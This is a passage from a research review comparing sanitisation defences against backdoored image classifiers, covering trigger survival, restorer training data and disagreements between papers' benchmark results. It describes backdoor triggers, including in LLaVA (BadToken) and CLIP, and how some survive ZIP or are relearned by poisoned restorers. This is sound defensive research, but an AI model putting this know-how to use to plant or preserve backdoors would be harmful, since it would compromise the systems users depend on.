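| Tags alone | 68.84% | 0.16% | 69.22% |
| Embeddings alone | 83.21% | 1.07% | 83.36% |
| Tags and embeddings | 83.18% | 0.99% | 83.18% |

With tags alone, accuracy fell by almost 16 points, even though Imagenette has only ten classes, all visually distinct. Given tags such as "church" and "tower", Stable Diffusion did not produce images that the classifier reliably recognised. The embeddings restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the useful information was in visual detail that the tags left out. Tags should help even less with dog breeds, because the word "dog" fits every class.

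The tags also gave the lowest ASR in this test and in the other complete results. The differences were small except for a cartoon overlay, where tags alone gave an ASR of 0.31% and an accuracy of 56.78%, while embeddings alone gave an ASR of 6.96% and an accuracy of 73.42%. A more detailed description seems to preserve more of both the object and the trigger.

Adding tags to the embeddings made no difference for the patch network, but raised accuracy for the cartoon overlay by 5.9 points, to 79.36%. For the warp attack, it lowered accuracy from 82.39% to 76.94%. This drop is doubtful, because the combined method's PA for that attack is 76.91% in this test but 82.34% in the main results. The gap between tags and embeddings is much larger than this discrepancy and appears for every attack with complete figures. The gap may still overstate the weakness of tags, since the restorer was trained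 to use both descriptions and could have performed badly when one was missing.

### When the trigger comes back

Miah and Bi tested ZIP and SampDetox on CIFAR-10 with a patch of 6 × 6 pixels. The attack succeeded 100% of the time after ZIP and 98.8% after SampDetox. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models may have reconstructed the patch. Yang and colleagues had used a chequerboard of 3 × 3 pixels on the same dataset, and their attack succeeded 7.17% of the time after ZIP and 2.11% after SampDetox.

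Alternatively, the larger patch may never have disappeared. Much of it would survive ZIP's blur if it contained broad areas of colour, and light noise does little to a strong pattern covering 36 pixels. Survival seems the likelier explanation, at least for ZIP, because a diffusion model that has never learned a patch is very unlikely to recreate it. Painting over the patch with plain grey before restoration would test this directly, by showing whether the patch reappears. The result matters for accuracy because removing a surviving trigger would require more damage to every image, whereas a trigger the restorer has learned would require a different restorer.

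Patches also survived ZIP in *BadToken* (2025), which studied backdoors in models that answer questions about images. Its researchers added noise, patches, watermarks and logos to pictures and asked a backdoored LLaVA model to describe them. In one example, the backdoor made the model describe two dogs as two cats. ZIP produced clear, faithful images, but they kept enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, particularly when the trigger was a patch. Li and colleagues, who developed BDFirewall, attribute this to ZIP altering the whole image in the same way for every kind of trigger.

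A restorer can learn a trigger if the trigger appears in its training images. Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images that included a patch trigger and used the model in DataElixir. A classifier trained on the resulting purified data had an ASR of 99.76% for that patch. The same diffusion model removed four other triggers, leaving an ASR of at most 1.54% for each. Anyone who downloads a restorer therefore relies on the source of its training data as well as the source of the classifier's.

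Natural objects cause the same problem without any tampering. Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox against an attack whose trigger combines two ordinary images. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 90.17% to 37.28%, but only 38.45% of the triggered images were classified correctly. They concede that SampDetox can't remove a visible trigger that the diffusion model has already learned as normal image content.

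### When the object changes

A restorer removes a trigger because pictures with triggers are rare or absent in its training data. For the same reason, it can also remove a rare marking from a benign object. Suppose a noisy input could have come from either of two pictures, one of a common breed and one of a rare breed, which differ by d = 2 on the scale used earlier. Of the restorer's training examples of these two breeds, 90% show the common one. If the restorer always outputs the picture that is more probable given the noisy input, its errors are as follows.

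| Noise level | Rare breed becomes common | Common breed becomes rare |
|---|---|---|
| a_t = 0.8 | 7% | 0.5% |
| a_t = 0.5 | 54% | 1.8% |

At the higher noise level, the restorer redraws more than half of the rare animals as common ones. If the test images had the same 90:10 mix, this would hardly affect average accuracy, because the overall error rate would be only 7%. A real diffusion model draws one of the plausible pictures at random instead of always choosing the most probable, but it would also favour the common breed.

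There is little direct evidence that restorers do this to benign images. Yu and colleagues show examples in which ZIP altered people, parachutes and statues, and one in which DataElixir altered a face. All of these images contained triggers, and damage from the triggers may have caused some of the changes. The examples also don't show whether the altered objects became more typical or just different.

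The closest measurement comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested SampDetox on photographs of 100 celebrities. They used four diffusion models with different training data and measured the accuracy of two backdoored networks on benign faces.

| Training data of the diffusion model | Patch network | Warp network |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| The same set of faces | 92.1% | 91.8% |
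| Other celebrity faces | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet, then some celebrity faces | 88.6% | 89.4% |

When the task was to tell 100 people's faces apart, the diffusion model trained on ImageNet lowered accuracy by 39 points for one network and 22 for the other. On CIFAR-10, replacing the usual diffusion model with one trained on ImageNet lowered accuracy on benign images by less than 1 point. Training on general images was enough to preserve the features that identify an object such as a ship, but not those that distinguish one person's face from another's.

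Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to poor denoising of faces, which could mean leftover noise as well as changed features. Some of the fall must come from distribution shift, because both networks received benign faces restored by the same process, and the warp network still recognised 72.4% of them. The restored faces therefore contained enough information for at least that accuracy. The patch network failed to use that information, perhaps because it had not trained on distorted images.

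## How do defences compare in side-by-side tests?

Three recent papers each test several sanitisers on one set of backdoored networks, so the results within each paper can be compared directly. Each paper also introduces its own defence: REFINE (Chen and colleagues, 2025), Lite-BD (Miah and Bi, February 2026) and SemPurify (Yu and colleagues, October 2026). Each group ran the rival defences itself and had an interest in its own defence doing best. The papers agree on some broad patterns, but their estimates of how much the same defence lowers accuracy on the same dataset differ by as much as 40 points.

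### The results

Chen and colleagues tested seven backdoor attacks on ResNet-18: a patch, PhysicalBA, an overlay, a warp, a rotation, a label-consistent attack and Adaptive-Patch, which is designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. They did not report PA. Miah and Bi tested ten attacks, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and an older design, VGG-11, for traffic signs. Yu and colleagues tested five attacks on ResNet-34: a patch, PhysicalBA, a noise overlay, a cartoon overlay and a warp.

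The table labels each test by the defence its paper proposes. Each cell lists accuracy on benign images, ASR and PA, in that order, as percentages averaged over the attacks.

| Test | Dataset | Base accuracy | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox | DataElixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFINE | CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 85.6 / 26.7 / – | 90.0 / 43.8 / – | 81.4 / 46.2 / – | – | – |
| REFINE | ImageNet, 50 classes | 67.5 | 63.8 / 33.0 / – | 55.5 / 54.8 / – | 61.1 / 56.1 / – | – | – |
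| Lite-BD | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 69.6 / 39.0 / 36.0 | – | 87.9 / 40.4 / 51.2 | 77.9 / 29.4 / 49.8 | – |
| Lite-BD | Fashion-MNIST | 93.2 | 28.1 / 45.1 / 20.2 | – | 86.7 / 36.9 / 56.8 | 84.3 / 23.3 / 71.3 | – |
| Lite-BD | GTSRB | 93.3 | 8.2 / 17.3 / 5.6 | – | 92.9 / 38.0 / 70.3 | 87.5 / 24.2 / 78.3 | – |
| SemPurify | CIFAR-10 | 89.5 | 65.3 / 21.9 / 43.5 | 88.3 / 40.3 / 45.9 | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7 | 78.1 / 0.9 / 74.5 | 88.6 / 1.3 / 68.9 |
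| SemPurify | GTSRB | 98.1 | 51.4 / 8.5 / 44.7 | 97.3 / 26.2 / 65.7 | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3 | 51.9 / 5.3 / 47.0 | 94.8 / 13.6 / 34.3 |
| SemPurify | Imagenette | 86.0 | 77.8 / 20.3 / 58.5 | 80.7 / 35.7 / 44.8 | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8 | 85.7 / 29.4 / 59.1 | 86.3 / 34.4 / 55.7 |

(The base accuracies are means over the backdoored networks. They differ slightly from some printed averages: Yu and colleagues include a network without a backdoor in theirs, and the 93.3% that Miah and Bi print for CIFAR-10 is a little above the mean of their ten entries.)

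ShrinkPad has the lowest ASR of the three defences in Miah and Bi's traffic-sign test, 17.3%, but only because it ruins the images. With ShrinkPad, the network classified 8.2% of benign signs and 5.6% of triggered signs correctly, and roughly three quarters of the triggered signs got a wrong label other than the attacker's. Miah and Bi write that Lite-BD has the lowest average ASR on this dataset, but its better version has an ASR of 20.0%, so this is true only if ShrinkPad is excluded.

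DataElixir looks much gentler. On traffic signs it kept 94.8% accuracy on benign images, but only 34.3% of triggered signs received their true label. Excluding the warp attack, which mostly got past the defence, an average of 3.0% of triggered signs received the attacker's label and 36.5% their true label. The remaining 60% or so received some other wrong label. If the benign signs that DataElixir alters are misclassified about as often as triggered ones, the 3.3-point loss in benign accuracy implies that it altered only about one benign sign in twenty.

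BDMAE handles patch triggers well but often fails against other triggers. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the ASR after BDMAE was between 3.2% and 10.3% for the four patch attacks, and between 84.8% and 100% for the overlay, warp and rotation attacks. Yu and colleagues found the same tendency on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 0.7% for the patch and 97.0% for the cartoon overlay. But on Imagenette, where they used a different cartoon on larger images, the ASR for the cartoon was 0.7%, although only 42.7% of the triggered images were classified correctly.

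BDMAE also loses more benign accuracy on larger images. It lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but 5.4 points on Imagenette and 11.9 on the ImageNet subset. Within Chen and colleagues' paper, BDMAE lowered accuracy the least of the three defences on CIFAR-10 and the most on ImageNet. ShrinkPad lost 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet, probably in part because removing a few rows of pixels matters less in a large image. A ranking based on CIFAR-10 may therefore be wrong for photographs of ordinary size.

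The table omits the three new defences. SemPurify had the highest average PA on each of its three datasets, between 82.6% and 85.8%, but on each, another defence kept higher accuracy on benign images. The version of Lite-BD that uses Real-ESRGAN did well on CIFAR-10, with 88.2% accuracy, an ASR of 7.2% and a PA of 82.1%. On traffic signs, its accuracy (82.6%) and PA (68.0%) were below those of ZIP and SampDetox. Miah and Bi report this result and point out that the diffusion models in the two rival defences had been trained on the datasets used in the comparison, while Lite-BD's restorers had not.

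### How far the papers disagree

The simplest case to compare across papers is a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, because all three groups tested one, as did Yang and colleagues when they introduced SampDetox. The table shows by how many percentage points each defence lowered accuracy on benign images.

| Test | Network | Patch in pixels | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
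| REFINE | ResNet-18 | 3 × 3 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 9.3 | – |
| SampDetox | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 3 × 3 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Lite-BD | ResNet-18 | 6 × 6 | 25.1 | – | 6.4 | 18.7 |
| SemPurify | ResNet-34 | 2 × 2 | 30.4 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 10.9 |

BDMAE's accuracy loss is consistently small in these tests, and ZIP's varies by a factor of a little over two. The losses for ShrinkPad and SampDetox vary far more. ShrinkPad loses less accuracy than ZIP in one test and three to five times as much in the others. SampDetox does best in its developers' own test, perhaps because they knew how to set it up or because they chose its settings after seeing results on the same attacks.

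The papers' security results differ too. On these networks, the patch attack's success rate after ZIP was 0.9% in Yu and colleagues' test, 7.2% in Yang and colleagues', 19.1% in Chen and colleagues' and 100% in Miah and Bi's. The success rate rises with the size of the patch, but size can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues used the same 3 × 3 patch in a label-consistent attack, the success rate after ZIP was 90.1%. Yang and colleagues also used the same patch for both attacks, and measured 2.1% for the label-consistent one.

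Results differ most on traffic signs. SampDetox lowered average accuracy by 46.2 points in Yu and colleagues' test, 5.8 in Miah and Bi's and 2.1 in Yang and colleagues'. ZIP lowered it by 16.8, 0.4 and 4.7 points in the same tests. Whether someone adopts SampDetox for a traffic-sign classifier could therefore depend on which paper they read.

### Does the type of network explain it?

Yu and colleagues used ResNet-34 for traffic signs and Miah and Bi used VGG-11, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of classifier explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. They ran SampDetox in front of both ResNet-34 and VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-11. Average accuracy on benign signs over ten attacks was 93.8% for ResNet-34 and 91.8% for VGG-19, compared with 97.6% and 94.9% for networks of the same types without a backdoor or a defence. These gaps of three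 or four points are far smaller than the 46-point gap that Yu and colleagues found with ResNet-34.

Chen and colleagues provide similar evidence for BDMAE. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with four quite different architectures, and the average accuracy loss ranged only from 1.5 points for DenseNet-121 to 3.0 for a vision transformer.

When ZIP's developers tested it on traffic signs, also with ResNet-34, a 2 × 2 patch and a 5% poisoning rate, average accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Yu and colleagues say they took their attack settings from those tests, so the difference of about 16 points probably comes from how they ran the defence or trained the networks.

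### The restorer's training data

A better explanation for SampDetox is that the groups used different diffusion models. Yu and colleagues assumed a strict black-box defender, so they set up every rival to work without clean data from the task. That would rule out a diffusion model trained on traffic signs. But Miah and Bi say they used a model trained on the test datasets, and Yang and colleagues also loaded a model trained for each dataset.

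Such a mismatch lowered one network's accuracy by 39 points in Yang and colleagues' experiment with celebrity faces, which used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. That is close to the 46-point drop that Yu and colleagues report for traffic signs.

The losses on their other datasets also fit this explanation. SampDetox lost 0.4 points on Imagenette, 11.4 on CIFAR-10 and 46.2 on traffic signs. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet would reproduce Imagenette's classes well, CIFAR-10's cars and birds fairly well, and the exact symbols on German road signs poorly. Imagenette's images are also 256 pixels wide, compared with 32 for the other two datasets, so its small loss could be due to resolution. But the loss on traffic signs is about four times the loss on CIFAR-10, even though both have the same resolution in this test.

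The diffusion model's training data doesn't explain the accuracy losses on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on ImageNet kept accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images almost as high as one trained on CIFAR-10 did. Miah and Bi used a model trained on CIFAR-10, and their defence still lowered benign accuracy by 15 points, more than Yu and colleagues' defence did.

### Strength settings

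The main texts of the Lite-BD and SemPurify papers don't give the noise settings for SampDetox. Yang and colleagues recommend 20 steps of light noise, which add about 5 brightness levels on their schedule but about 10 on the standard linear schedule used by many pretrained models. Their limit of 120 steps for heavy noise also allows about twice as much noise on the standard schedule as on theirs.

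A tester could therefore follow the recommendation exactly and apply twice the intended noise. Yang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks lost roughly 10 points at about 10 levels of light noise, and the losses in the two later papers were 11 and 15 points. The similar losses suggest this may have happened, but neither paper confirms which schedule the testers used.

Similar mistakes are possible with ZIP. Its developers blurred traffic signs but kept their colour, and used greyscale copies only for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' BDFirewall paper describes ZIP simply as greyscaling followed by blurring. Applying both steps to traffic signs would force the diffusion model to guess their colours, which help distinguish one sign from another.

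The size of the blur is ambiguous as well. ZIP's diffusion model works on large images, so testers have to enlarge a small image or tile it with others into a mosaic. In a mosaic, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels merges 16 pixels of the original sign. If the tester instead enlarges a 32-pixel sign to 256 pixels, the same block covers half the width of one original pixel, and averaging it removes almost nothing. Two tests that both report "ZIP with a 4-pixel blur" could therefore differ widely in accuracy and ASR.

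### The choice of test images

Some of Miah and Bi's figures suggest that they measured different rates on different images. After ZIP, their traffic-sign network with an overlay backdoor has a PA of 36.0% and an ASR of 77.4%, which add up to 113.4%. Including the target class can explain at most about 6 points of the 13.4-point excess, because no class makes up more than about 6% of the standard test set.

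Another odd result is that, on Fashion-MNIST, the network with a label-consistent backdoor classified 85.8% of benign images correctly without a defence and 93.3% after ZIP. Sanitising can raise accuracy, but 7.5 points is a large gain for a defence that usually lowers it. The difference may arise because the base accuracy includes the target class and the sanitised accuracy leaves it out. A label-consistent attack poisons only that class, so the network may rely on the trigger and fail to recognise the class without it. If the network got every target-class image wrong, 85.8% accuracy across all ten classes would mean 95.3% across the other nine, about the same as the other Fashion-MNIST networks' base accuracy. ZIP would then have lowered accuracy on those nine classes by 2 points.

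Mismatches like these can move an average by several points and reverse a close ranking, but they can't explain the difference between a loss of 6 points and one of 46. Random sampling can't either, since even a test on 1,000 images has a standard error of only about 1 point at these accuracies.

### Training augmentation

Networks also differ in how much their training images were varied, a process called augmentation. Chen and colleagues' results suggested that PhysicalBA's varied training images protect a network's accuracy from ShrinkPad, and Yu and colleagues' results allow a second test. On benign CIFAR-10 images, ShrinkPad lowered the PhysicalBA network's accuracy by 3.1 points, from 94.6% to 91.5%. It lowered accuracy by 30.4 points, from 88.4% to 58.0%, for the network with an ordinary patch, and by 28.8 to 30.1 points for the other three networks.

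The PhysicalBA network's base accuracy is also about 6 points higher than the others', which suggests that its benign training images were more varied too. The pattern is the same on Imagenette, where ShrinkPad lowered the PhysicalBA network's accuracy by 0.5 points and that of the other four by 8.5 to 12.8 points.

The pattern does not hold on traffic signs, where the PhysicalBA network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 43.9%, almost as far as the patch network's. This exception in Yu and colleagues' table is more likely to come from how they trained that one network, or how they ran ShrinkPad on it, than from anything about traffic signs, such as their symbols becoming illegible when shrunk. After ShrinkPad, PhysicalBA still succeeded 91.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on Imagenette, but only 3.0% on traffic signs. Both the benign signs and the trigger failed as if the network had never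 trained on varied images. When ZIP's developers ran the same combination of attack, defence and dataset, the network kept 97.4% accuracy and the attack succeeded every time.

Augmentation probably explains much of the disagreement about ShrinkPad. It may be why Chen and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks lost only 6 or 7 points of accuracy, although Chen and colleagues don't say how they augmented the benign images. It can't be the only cause, because Miah and Bi's networks had higher base accuracies and still lost about 23 points on average. Miah and Bi may have used ShrinkPad to shrink the images more.

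This kind of augmentation doesn't help against diffusion-based defences. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, SampDetox lowered the PhysicalBA network's accuracy by 13.1 points and the patch network's by 10.9. ZIP lowered them by 7.6 and 5.9 points. Learning to recognise a smaller, off-centre car doesn't teach a network to recognise one that a diffusion model has redrawn. Augmentation therefore doesn't explain the disagreements about SampDetox and ZIP, and the best candidates are still the restorer's training data and the strength settings.

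### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would run every defence on the same trained networks and the same benign and triggered image files. In the three papers, two tests of "BadNets on CIFAR-10" can differ in patch size, share of poisoned images, architecture and augmentation. The comparison should include several networks for each attack, since one badly trained network can distort an average over five. It should also include networks without a backdoor, as Abad and colleagues recommend. Publishing the weights would let a later group add a new defence without retraining the networks. All the rates should treat the target class the same way.

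The defences should also have the same information. A diffusion model trained on traffic signs gives SampDetox an advantage that Lite-BD and SemPurify don't have, but testing SampDetox without that model may greatly understate how well it works for users who have one. Some users have such a model and others don't, so it makes sense to test each restorer once with general training data and once with data from the task, and to compare it only with defences given the same kind of data.

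The strength of the defences is hardest to equalise, because a masking ratio, a blur width and a number of noise steps have no common unit. Adjusting every defence to the same loss of accuracy would solve this, but a defender with no clean images couldn't do it. For that case, each defence should keep one setting across all datasets and attacks, chosen before the testers see any triggers. Either way, papers should describe the settings by their effect on the image, for example by giving the amount of noise in brightness levels instead of steps.

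Testers should also check that they can reproduce a rival's published result before reporting a new one. If SampDetox loses 2 points of accuracy in its developers' tests and 46 in someone else's, testers could find out why with a small experiment. They would run SampDetox on one ResNet-34 traffic-sign network with two diffusion models, one trained on signs and one on ImageNet. They would test each model with light noise of about 5 and about 10 brightness levels, scaling the heavy noise to match. These four runs would separate the effect of the diffusion model's training data from that of the noise.

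## Do fine-grained and varied datasets lose more accuracy?

Sanitising usually lowers accuracy more on fine-grained datasets, whose classes differ only in small details, as dog breeds do. The effect of high variation within each class (intra-class variance) is less clear. Variation alone does little harm, but it can lower accuracy if a restorer has learned only the common forms of a class.

A dataset can be fine-grained or varied without being both. Speed-limit signs for different speeds look very similar, but the sign for each speed has a fixed design. In a dataset of chairs and elephants, the chairs can have very different designs, but few could be mistaken for an elephant.

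### Closeness and variety in the two-class model

The two-class model used earlier to explain information loss can separate the effects of closeness and variety. The class averages are +m and −m, so a small m means that the classes are close together. A large standard deviation s means that each class is varied. If sanitising adds random noise with standard deviation t, accuracy falls from Φ(m/s) to

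Φ(m / √(s² + t²))

The table shows the effect of noise with t = 1.

| Classes | m | s | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart, moderately varied | 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 1.6 |
| Close, moderately varied | 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 8.1 |
| Far apart, very varied | 3 | 3 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 1.3 |
| Close, nearly uniform | 1 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 83.4% | 16.6 |

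Moving the classes closer together raises the accuracy loss from 1.6 to 8.1 points. Making each class more varied lowers the loss slightly, to 1.3 points, because the noise adds little to a spread that is already wide. The noise increases the total spread from 3 to 3.16 when s = 3, but from 0.25 to 1.03 when s = 0.25.

Two rows start from the same accuracy, 84.1%, but lose very different amounts, so base accuracy is a poor guide to how much a dataset will lose. The largest loss is in the last row, where the classifier was almost perfect because it relied on a small but very consistent difference. A good classifier of dog breeds or road signs may also rely on small differences and so lose a lot of accuracy.

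The pattern is much the same for distribution shift. If the sanitiser adds 1 to every input and the classifier keeps its old boundary, accuracy in the four rows falls by 1.0, 10.3, 1.3 and 25.0 points.

### How variety can raise or lower the loss

A generative restorer reproduces familiar things better than unfamiliar ones, which violates the two-class model's assumption that sanitising affects every image in the same way.

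Suppose teapots come in ten equally common designs, and the restorer's training images included only eight of them. The restorer reproduces those eight faithfully and redraws the other two as something more typical. If the classifier labelled all the teapots in those two designs correctly before they were redrawn, but now mistakes half of them for another class, such as jugs, accuracy on teapots falls by 2/10 × 1/2, or 10 percentage points. If teapots came only in the eight familiar designs, accuracy on them would not fall.

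The other redrawn teapots still look like teapots, so the classifier labels them correctly. Variety therefore lowers accuracy only if unfamiliar examples look enough like another class to be mistaken for it. By this reasoning, datasets that are both varied and fine-grained are most at risk.

Variety in the training data can also protect a classifier from losing accuracy. *Mask and Restore* (2023), the paper that introduced BDMAE, tested the same three-pixel blur on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, both at 32 × 32 pixels. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 but only from 98.5% to 97.7% on the signs, even though some signs differ only by a single digit.

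The likely reason is that the sign classifier had already learned to recognise blurred signs. The original photographs range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, according to *Beyond Small Patches*, and enlarging the smallest to 32 × 32 blurs them. A network can therefore stay accurate on fine-grained classes after a strong alteration if it was trained on images with a similar one.

### Pet breeds and everyday objects

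Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a fine-grained dataset with a general one. They put six defences in front of CLIP and tested them against BadCLIP, an attack whose trigger is a nearly invisible pattern. The fine-grained dataset was OxfordPets, which covers breeds of cat and dog, and the general one was Caltech101, which covers 101 kinds of object. The table shows how far accuracy on benign images fell, in percentage points.

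| Defence | Caltech101 (base accuracy 92.0%) | OxfordPets (base accuracy 96.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| SemPurify | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| ZIP | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| SampDetox | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| DataElixir | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BDMAE | 5.8 | 9.2 |

Five of the six defences lowered accuracy more on OxfordPets. With ZIP and SampDetox, which restore the whole image with a diffusion model, the loss was more than four times as large.

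DataElixir is the exception, probably because it leaves most benign images unchanged. Its results on triggered images, which it is supposed to alter, fit the general pattern better. On OxfordPets, 91.4% of triggered images received their true label, 4.6 points below base accuracy, while on Caltech101 the gap was 0.7 points. Triggers that DataElixir failed to remove may explain part of the OxfordPets gap, since 6.3% of the triggered pet images still received the attacker's label.

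The difference in base accuracy doesn't explain why ZIP lowered accuracy more on OxfordPets than on Caltech101. In the two-class model, noise that lowers accuracy from 92.0% to 90.7%, as ZIP did on Caltech101, would lower it from 96.0% to 95.0%, but the measured accuracy on OxfordPets was 90.2%. The number of classes doesn't explain it either, because Caltech101 has almost three times as many as OxfordPets.

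*Beyond Small Patches* describes Caltech101 as having high variability within its classes. Accuracy on Caltech101 falls only slightly, as the two-class model predicts for classes that are varied but far apart.

Two datasets are a small sample, and they differ in more than how similar their classes are. Their photographs show different kinds of scene, and a restorer may reconstruct some subjects better than others. OxfordPets may be an easy case for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred dog breeds. Fine-grained datasets of subjects that ImageNet covers less thoroughly, such as fungi or aircraft models, could lose more accuracy.

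CLIP also seems to tolerate altered images better than the small networks used in most sanitisation tests. ShrinkPad lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than 3 points on both datasets, compared with about 30 points for most of Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The losses in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a smaller pet classifier would lose.

### More classes at the same resolution

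*Mask and Restore* also tested subsets of ImageNet with 10, 50 and 100 classes. All the images were 224 pixels wide, and all the classifiers were pretrained ResNet-50 networks. The table shows the accuracy lost on benign images, in points, averaged over several patch triggers.

| Defence | 10 classes (base 89.5%) | 50 classes (base 84.0%) | 100 classes (base 82.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad, strong | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
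| Blur, strong | 4.7 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| BDMAE, large autoencoder | 5.6 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| BDMAE, small autoencoder | 9.6 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| PatchCleanser | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Most of the defences lowered accuracy more as the number of classes grew. PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image and compares the resulting predictions, lowered it less as the number grew. For BDMAE, the pattern doesn't depend on the backdoor. With the large autoencoder, it lowered the accuracy of networks that had no backdoor by 4.5, 11.7 and 12.9 points.

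The side-by-side tests gave similar losses for BDMAE, 5.4 points on Imagenette and 11.9 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

The number of classes seems to matter less than whether an image closely resembles another class. Doubling the classes from 50 to 100 added only 1.4 points to the accuracy loss with the large autoencoder. A new class can cause errors only if some images of the existing classes resemble it, and many new classes resemble none of them. This is an inference, because the subsets were the first classes in alphabetical order and the paper did not measure how similar they were.

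BDMAE's search for triggers is also a weakness when classes look similar. If two species of bird differ only in wing colour, hiding the wing in a benign image may change the predicted label, so BDMAE may treat the wing as a trigger and replace it. Blurring and ShrinkPad don't search for triggers, which may be why their accuracy losses grew less.

Chen and Lu similarly compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which has equally small images but 100 classes. They used the same classifier architecture for both datasets and tested three purifiers intended to remove adversarial noise.

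| Purifier | Points lost on CIFAR-10 (base 94.8%) | Points lost on CIFAR-100 (base 81.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (diffusion model) | 6 to 7 | 19.7 |
| DISCO (trained to reproduce clean images) | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| MAEP (their own masked autoencoder) | 2.5 | 8.0 |

These purifiers target a different attack, but the figures are relevant here because they come from unattacked images and networks without a backdoor. A backdoor defence might have to damage benign images more, because adversarial noise is faint and a setting that removes it may be too weak to remove a visible patch.

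CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which makes its classifier weaker and perhaps more fragile. Similar classes therefore can't explain all of the larger losses on CIFAR-100.

One backdoor defence, TRIM, did not lose more accuracy on fine-grained or varied datasets. *Beyond Small Patches*, which introduced TRIM, tested it against a patch, an overlay and a physical-style patch. On average, accuracy on benign images fell by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100, whose classes the paper calls fine-grained, and 2.1 on Caltech101. For the CIFAR-100 network with the ordinary patch, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.4%.

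TRIM replaces only the regions it flags as suspicious, so these averages depend heavily on how often it flags part of a benign image. They don't show how accurately a classifier would label CIFAR-100 images that TRIM had altered.

### Faces and cars

Telling people apart is a fine-grained task. *Mask and Restore* tested it with photographs of 170 people from VGGFace2, a public face dataset, on backdoored networks with a base accuracy of 95.5%. The strong blur lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, BDMAE's large autoencoder by about 2.6 and strong ShrinkPad by 7.2.

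The blur barely lowered accuracy on benign images because a three-pixel filter removes very little from a face 224 pixels wide. It also did little to stop the attack, since 89.4% of triggered images still received the attacker's label.

Februus lowered accuracy far more, by 30 points or more with a ResNet-50 classifier and by about 10 with a VGG-16, probably because it often cuts out part of the face in a benign photograph. The generator that refilled the hole came from Februus's developers, so a poorly suited generator probably doesn't explain the loss.

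DiffPure changed people's expressions and facial features. *Mask and Restore* suggests that this is why DiffPure's accuracy on benign images was low, since face recognition depends on such details. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on celebrity faces fell steeply when SampDetox used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet.

BDMAE's result on faces goes against the general pattern. It lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on faces of 170 people but by 12.8 points on 100 ImageNet classes, even though the faces are presumably harder to tell apart. Perhaps its autoencoder restores smooth skin more accurately than foliage or feathers, so fewer areas of a face look suspicious. A fine-grained dataset can lose relatively little accuracy if the defence leaves most of each image unchanged.

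An experiment on adversarial noise shows why a defence has less freedom to alter images when classes are close. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, used image generators that describe a picture by a series of up to 24 codes. The early codes mostly control overall shape and the later ones control finer details. Their defence mixes each code with a random one and then draws the picture again:

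zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)·eᵢ + αᵢ·rᵢ

Here eᵢ is a code taken from the image, rᵢ is a random code and αᵢ is the share replaced. The aim is to keep whatever determines the label and replace everything else, including the attacker's changes.

The defence was tested on three tasks: telling men from women, identifying 100 celebrities, and sorting cars by type. For the first task, it could replace so much of a photograph that the output looked very different from the original. For the celebrities, it could alter only a few details without changing who the person appeared to be.

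Serez and colleagues also tested 512 random sets of α values on each task. Accuracy tended to be higher when α rose more consistently from the coarse codes to the fine ones, with a correlation of 0.61 for the celebrities, 0.27 for men and women and 0.21 for cars. The researchers suggest that the features identifying a person are spread over many of the codes, whereas coarser categories depend on only a few.

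The car images came from Stanford Cars, a fine-grained dataset, but the experiment grouped them into four body types (coupe, hatchback, SUV and minivan), so it doesn't test fine distinctions between car models. For both the cars and the celebrities, the researchers had to limit α to 0.7 because higher values lowered accuracy on clean images too much. Similarity between classes can't explain that limit for the cars, so it may not fully explain it for the celebrities either.

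The main results of this experiment are attack success rates on 100 images per task, so they don't show how much accuracy a fine-grained dataset would lose. The limit on what a defence can safely replace should apply equally to backdoors, but the protection may not, because the method assumes that the attacker's changes are imperceptible details. A large patch or a recognisable object could survive in the codes that the defence keeps.

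### Images the restorer hasn't learned

The teapot example depends on a restorer pulling unusual images towards its training data. Chen and Lu explain that the amount of noise controls how strong this pull is. A diffusion purifier returns the image unchanged if it adds no noise, and at the maximum it replaces the original with a random picture like those it trained on. Purifiers work between these extremes, so an unusual image comes out somewhat closer to a typical one.

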